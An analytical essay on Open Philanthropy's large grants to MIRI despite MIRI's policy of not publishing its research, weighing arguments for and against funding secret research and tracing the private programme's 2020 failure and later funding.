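The grants grew partly because MIRI was expanding quickly and partly because Open Philanthropy chose to fund a larger share of its budget. MIRI added eight research staff in the two years to December 2019, and a ninth, due to start in February, would bring the team to 20. Its spending doubled between 2018 and 2020, while Open Philanthropy's support tripled. If Open Philanthropy had funded the same share as in 2018, it would have given about $2.8 million in 2020. MIRI's growth explains a little under half of the increase, and the larger share explains the rest.

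Even the first part does not measure need precisely, because MIRI's budget depended partly on what donors gave. MIRI (2018) reported that unexpectedly generous support had led it to spend more that year on workshops, salaries and offices. The 2020 grant also seems to have surprised MIRI, which said that this and two smaller grants had left it in an "unexpectedly good position" to grow.

Open Philanthropy has not said why its 2020 grant exceeded its usual limit of half an organisation's budget. The grant may have been meant to make up for MIRI's disappointing fundraiser two months earlier, though MIRI did not urgently need the money, since it began 2020 with enough cash for 1.2 to 1.4 years.

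MIRI had not reported any breakthrough either. In December 2019 Soares wrote that progress on the new research had been "slower than expected". He felt less confused every week and expected exciting results reasonably soon, but was disappointed not to have more of them already. This was MIRI's last public account of the research before it received its largest grant. A year later MIRI said that the project had largely failed.

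### Did Open Philanthropy fund MIRI on trust?

*Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* says that Open Philanthropy saw the basic pros and cons of supporting MIRI much as it had in "past writeups", and that the committee's combined judgments determined the amount. The 2020 grant page repeats this. Neither page mentions the nondisclosure policy. In 2016, Open Philanthropy had said that it would probably want a stronger case for MIRI's research, or some other new benefit, before renewing its support. Neither page says whether MIRI had met that condition.

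The reference to past write-ups looks like the committee's standard wording. Open Philanthropy used almost the same sentence for a grant to the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group whose grant page mentions no policy of withholding research. The sentence is therefore very weak evidence about what members thought of MIRI's secrecy, including whether they had judged that nothing important had changed.

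The earlier write-ups also do not fit the new situation well, because they do not assess the programme that had since become MIRI's largest focus. Their discussion of the research covers only Agent Foundations, the earlier machine learning agenda and logical induction. The reasons they give for supporting MIRI, other than its papers, still mostly applied.

A funder could check some of what the grants paid for without reading any private research. In 2019 Open Philanthropy listed a summer fellowship, internships and workshops for computer scientists alongside alignment research. MIRI ran eight of these workshops in 2018, and one attendee joined its staff and four became interns. But MIRI spent most of its money on staff, and its main activity was research.

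Whether the research was funded "on trust" depends on what the committee saw. Its members read materials that MIRI submitted, which could have ranged from a budget and a short progress report to confidential technical results. Neither MIRI, Open Philanthropy, nor any committee member appears to have said publicly whether anyone outside MIRI read the private work.

The nearest evidence concerns what MIRI shared with other researchers. In a November 2019 Q&A, *I’m Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, Shlegeris said he could not answer many questions about his technical work. He also described a conversation with a safety researcher at another organisation in which neither could tell the other some of what they knew from their jobs. So MIRI was not sharing everything even with sympathetic researchers elsewhere, but it may have treated its largest funder differently.

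A thorough technical review seems unlikely. The committee was dividing money among several organisations, and Open Philanthropy said that its oversight fell short of what it wanted. It seems more likely that one or two advisers heard about the work in private conversations, as Dewey and Christiano had in 2016. The committee would then have relied on the advisers' judgment as well as MIRI's. Other donors had to rely on Open Philanthropy without knowing which of these had happened, although it could have told them whether anyone had seen the research without revealing anything about its content.

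## Should a funder pay for research that outsiders cannot read?

In December 2018, a month after MIRI announced its nondisclosure policy, a donor who posts as Larks described the dilemma the policy created for funders. Larks reviewed AI safety organisations every year for six years, comparing what each had produced with what it spent. For 2018 he found almost nothing new from MIRI, which expected to spend about $4.8 million in 2019. He wrote that charlatans can take advantage of donors who pay people for work they say is important but has to be secret, but that refusing to pay gives researchers a financial reason to reveal dangerous ideas.

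Larks had once been a summer fellow at MIRI, had donated to it for many years, and said its staff had been generous with their time in helping him understand their work. But he decided that he could not "in good faith" give to MIRI that year because of its "lack of disclosure". He wrote his decision in rot13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that readers could make up their own minds first. He also mentioned MIRI's large reserves and its budget, which was bigger than that of any other group he covered except perhaps the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. He planned to give to two other research groups instead.

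He held other organisations to a similar standard. In his 2021 review, he complained that the Future of Humanity Institute was very difficult to assess because its university had temporarily banned it from fundraising and he did not know why. By then he had conflicts of interest, some of which he could not disclose, and he told readers to assume that he might have a conflict involving every group in the review.

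That review was his last. One of his reasons for stopping was that large funders had left small donors with little to add. He reasoned that if Open Philanthropy already supported a big organisation, a small donation would mostly replace money Open Philanthropy would have given anyway, and that a small donor who backed an organisation it had turned down was quite likely to be wrong. Donors who accept this argument rely on the large funder's judgment instead of their own, so they have more need to know what it is based on.

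### The case for paying

The best argument for funding private research is that publication is irreversible. If secret work turns out to be useless, the funder has lost some money, and the researchers can still release their results later. But nobody can take back a published idea that helps people build dangerous AI. Larks took this argument seriously. He reasoned that if secret research was necessary, someone would have to do it, and he was not sure that anyone was much better placed than MIRI.

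David Manheim drew a comparison with biosecurity in the comments on Bensinger's *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018). People who work to prevent biological attacks avoid discussing some of their work in public because it could prompt bad actors to look into the same things. The comparison supports secrecy about a recognised danger better than secrecy about most of an organisation's research, and Soares did not know whether MIRI's results would be dangerous.

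Ben Pace, who had defended the 2017 grant, was more impressed by how the policy could help researchers concentrate. He quoted the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck, who said three years of working alone had given him the confidence to ignore what his colleagues took for granted. Pace thought the policy was sensible for an organisation that cared only about research progress, but very bad for building up the field.

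### The case against

Larks listed some less flattering reasons why an organisation might publish nothing. It might have failed to produce anything publishable, its staff might enjoy believing that they had exciting secrets, or they might be doing something bad and not want to get caught. The second is the most worrying for a group like MIRI, because sincere people can fool themselves too. A funder sees no publications whether the work is going well or badly, so it can't tell when to stop funding it.

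A general policy of paying for secret research would also affect who applies. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten groups want money for private research, one of them would produce something valuable, and the funder cannot tell which. Paying for ten grants to get one success may still be worthwhile. If the policy then attracts 40 more groups that would produce nothing valuable, each success costs 50 grants. This objection applies less to the MIRI grants than to a general policy, because Open Philanthropy already knew MIRI well. It is still a good reason for a funder to explain why it is making an exception when it funds secret work.

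Secrecy also has drawbacks for other researchers. Donald Hobson pointed out in the same comments that many of the people who would eventually make breakthroughs were not yet researchers, and that they prepared by reading MIRI's existing work. A doctoral student in the field said it would be frustrating to spend a dissertation duplicating what MIRI had already found. John Maxwell argued that several independent teams were less likely to all overlook the same fatal flaw. He also hoped the teams could combine the best parts of their approaches, which they can't do if one of them doesn't share its work. A funder that supports the whole field has more reason than MIRI to care about these drawbacks.

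### Could a safeguard replace publication?

Larks suggested that major donors could read MIRI's secret work and vouch for it to everyone else. He was not aware of MIRI already doing this. Nobody has said publicly whether Open Philanthropy's committee or advisers read any of it.

A reader with access could at least have confirmed that the work existed and asked MIRI how it planned to deal with obvious difficulties. One commenter, Charlie Steiner, raised a good one from the short public description alone. He argued that anything that can recognise cats in pictures is going to be complicated, so replacing neural networks would not by itself make AI easy to understand. He thought it might help to build systems from reusable parts small enough for a person to follow. But access would not have settled whether the agenda mattered, since Open Philanthropy and MIRI had disagreed about that in 2016,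 when both could read the papers.

A donor could also rely on the researchers' character. Larks thought this could work if the researchers had impeccable morals and the donor understood their moral code, but he did not think MIRI, or many other organisations, met that standard. Later evidence was more favourable to MIRI. In December 2020 it announced that its main private programme had largely failed, which outsiders could not have discovered. It also decided not to hold a fundraiser that winter, partly because it wanted to wait until its plans were more solid. An organisation trying to exploit its donors would probably have done neither, although an honest organisation can still have a bad research plan.

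Occasional public results would have been of limited help to a funder, because a good paper was evidence that MIRI's staff were capable but not that the private programme was making progress.

References from outsiders have a similar limitation. In April 2020 the Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller source of grants for work on long-term risks, gave $40,000 to a researcher with little public work, mainly because of strong references and a few conversations. That seems reasonable for a modest grant to one person. A useful referee for MIRI would have needed to see the private research, and it is not clear that anyone outside the organisation had. Without such a referee, the funder has to judge the people, as it largely did in 2017 when it relied on one reviewer of a public paper.

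Shorter grants would probably have been the most practical safeguard. Two months after Soares reported slower progress than expected, Open Philanthropy made its largest grant, which covered two years. Within ten months, MIRI's leaders gave up on the programme as their main focus. Because the grant was general support, MIRI could spend the second year's money on whatever work came next, but Open Philanthropy had committed that money before anyone knew what the work would be. With a one-year grant, Open Philanthropy would have been deciding whether to renew at about the time MIRI announced the failure.

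The usual objection is that researchers need steady funding to plan and hire. Larks argued against large reserves in general, because they insulate an organisation from the need to convince its donors, and a year's worth should give it enough time to raise more. Milestones would not have had to be public, since MIRI could have given its forecasts to a funder in confidence.

Larks also suggested paying individual researchers after they had done useful work. This avoids paying in advance for uncertain results, but somebody still has to read the results, and an organisation with 20 researchers has to pay salaries in the meantime.

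A funder could also ask for facts about undisclosed research that are not dangerous to share. During MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum asked it for a list of its outputs and budgets over several years. For projects too dangerous to describe, the commenter wanted details such as the hours staff had spent, the type of project and whether it was still going. A MIRI employee replied that MIRI didn't publish complete lists because it wanted to be free to try many strange things without justifying each one exhaustively, not because it feared speeding up AI. The employee added that donors who preferred to buy a specific product should send MIRI less money.

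This position is coherent, but it has little to do with information hazards. The employee was describing MIRI's general attitude, not the private programme in particular. Still, it suggests a funder should ask which facts are missing because they are dangerous and which because nobody wanted to write them down.

### A smaller grant with a better explanation

The Long-Term Future Fund gave MIRI $100,000 in the same round. In the fund's *April 2020* (2020) report, Helen Toner, formerly of Open Philanthropy, explained the grant in two paragraphs. She admitted that MIRI was hard to evaluate, partly because the case for its public work depended on guesses about how AI research would develop and partly because much of its other work was not public.

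Toner then named the evidence that had persuaded her anyway: the team's track record, the quality of some recent hires, and signs that MIRI could produce work that established outside reviewers rated very highly. The main sign was that *The Journal of Philosophy*, a leading journal, had accepted one of MIRI's papers on decision theory. Two months earlier, Open Philanthropy had made a grant 77 times as large, and it cited no evidence of this kind on the page for that grant.

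Toner was specific enough that a reader can check how strong her evidence is. Soares and Ben Levinstein had presented the paper at a workshop in 2017, more than a year before the nondisclosure policy. It was a philosophical paper about making decisions, not part of the search for an alternative to gradient descent. It was therefore good evidence that Soares, MIRI's executive director, could do respected work, but very weak evidence about the programme that was then MIRI's largest focus. Donors could see from Toner's explanation what they were relying on, although it did not solve the problem of secret research.

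The fund's managers also valued being able to read the results. In the same report, Matt Wage explained a $68,200 grant to Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. Because the organisation often published its findings, he expected it to be "pretty clear" whether the research was good, which would help others decide whether to stop investing in it.

### What became of the private research

MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) reported less concrete progress than MIRI had expected and said the institute was scaling the work back. In a strategy update MIRI published the same month, Soares wrote that the search for an alternative to gradient descent had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus.

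Soares did not know whether the fault lay in how MIRI had carried out the project, in the difficulty of the problem or in the theory behind it. Part of the trouble was slow progress, which he thought was a reason to give up and try something else because the field was working to a deadline. Some of the staff left, some moved to other experiments and some tried to rescue the work. MIRI had not become more optimistic about other people's approaches.

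The failure was probably less useful to other researchers than a public one would have been. When a group publishes a failed attempt, others can look for the mistake or avoid repeating it. In this case, even the project's leader could not say what had gone wrong, and outsiders lacked the material to work it out.

MIRI employees have since described the outcome in different ways. One wrote that Soares and Yudkowsky did not think all of MIRI's research had been fruitless, but thought the results were arriving too slowly to matter. In the 2025 discussion, another said that a "research push of 2020/2021" had been "absolutely the right bet" but had produced essentially nothing. He seems to have meant the programme that began in 2017 or its continuation, though his dates are slightly late for it.

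### MIRI's change of direction

In January 2024 Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. The main policy goal was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. MIRI had lost hope that anyone would solve the technical problem in time, and the public and policymakers had taken the danger more seriously than MIRI expected. One staff member disagreed in a footnote, arguing that MIRI's strength in the longer term was still research.

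Bourgon also said that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two language models from OpenAI, had impressed some of his colleagues more than they had expected. Both came from deep learning, as have the most capable systems since. Open Philanthropy's advisers had expected least from MIRI's work in this situation, and so far they have been right. MIRI may still have been right to look for an alternative, because by its own view of the danger, a successful search would have been most valuable in this situation.

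### Has the funder supported MIRI since?

A July 2025 copy of Open Philanthropy's page on the 2019 grant lists no related grants to MIRI after 2020. The list may be incomplete, but there is no public sign of a later general support grant. MIRI did not urgently need one, because donors gave enough in 2020 and 2021 that it held no fundraiser until December 2025, while spending between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year.

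Open Philanthropy does not appear to have given a reason for the gap. One critic, who had helped run the Long-Term Future Fund, claimed that MIRI and many other long-established groups could no longer get money from Open Philanthropy, and blamed this on excessive concern for reputation. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on Open Philanthropy's AI policy grants, said that misconceptions about what his team funded were spreading, but he did not explain the decision about MIRI.

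Muehlhauser distinguished Open Philanthropy's recommendations from the donors' preferences. Good Ventures, for example, did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy work, and Open Philanthropy looked for other donors to pay for it. The absence of a grant could therefore reflect either organisation's view. He also thought that people who believed Yudkowsky's warnings should make their case "loudly and repeatedly", though he was less certain than Yudkowsky that superintelligence would kill everyone.

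In early 2026 Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune had paid for most of the earlier grants, gave MIRI $10 million, more than any single grant Open Philanthropy had recommended for it. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) lists the donation under Moskovitz's own name, not as a grant from Coefficient Giving, and gives no reason for it. The 2025 fundraiser had brought in $3.4 million, including matching funds, against a goal of $6 million.

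By the time of the gift, MIRI was a different kind of organisation, whose work donors could largely see, so it would be a mistake to read the gift as a late endorsement of the secret research. Soares and Yudkowsky had published a bestselling book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in 2025, and in autumn 2026 MIRI was giving away copies and publishing a policy memo about China.

### Was it a bad decision?

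The private programme's failure alone is very weak evidence that funding it was a mistake. Suppose the programme had either a 10% or a 1% chance of success. It would fail 90% of the time in the first case and 99% of the time in the second. Someone who thought the two cases equally likely beforehand should now put the probability of the second at about 52% (0.99 ÷ 1.89), barely up from 50%. Any funder that practises hits-based giving will have many failures like this, including some from excellent decisions.

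What the committee knew in February 2020 would be much better evidence. The grant would look poor if nobody had asked MIRI how the private research was going, or if members knew it was going badly and had no particular reason to increase their support. It would look much better if a competent adviser had seen the work and thought its chance of success justified the grant, or if members had valued MIRI mostly for other work, such as its public research and workshops. Open Philanthropy could probably answer these questions now without revealing any technical ideas.

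Written forecasts would help too. One sceptic of MIRI lost an even $1,000 bet with the researcher Carl Shulman about whether Open Philanthropy's next review of MIRI's research would be more favourable, but that bet was about the funder's opinion, not whether the research would work. The MIRI employee who defended the failed research push also said that MIRI seemed "pretty calibrated" when it estimated a project's chance of working out. If that is true, about one in ten of the projects it gave a 10% chance should have succeeded. MIRI could show this by releasing its old estimates with the results, even without the projects' names.
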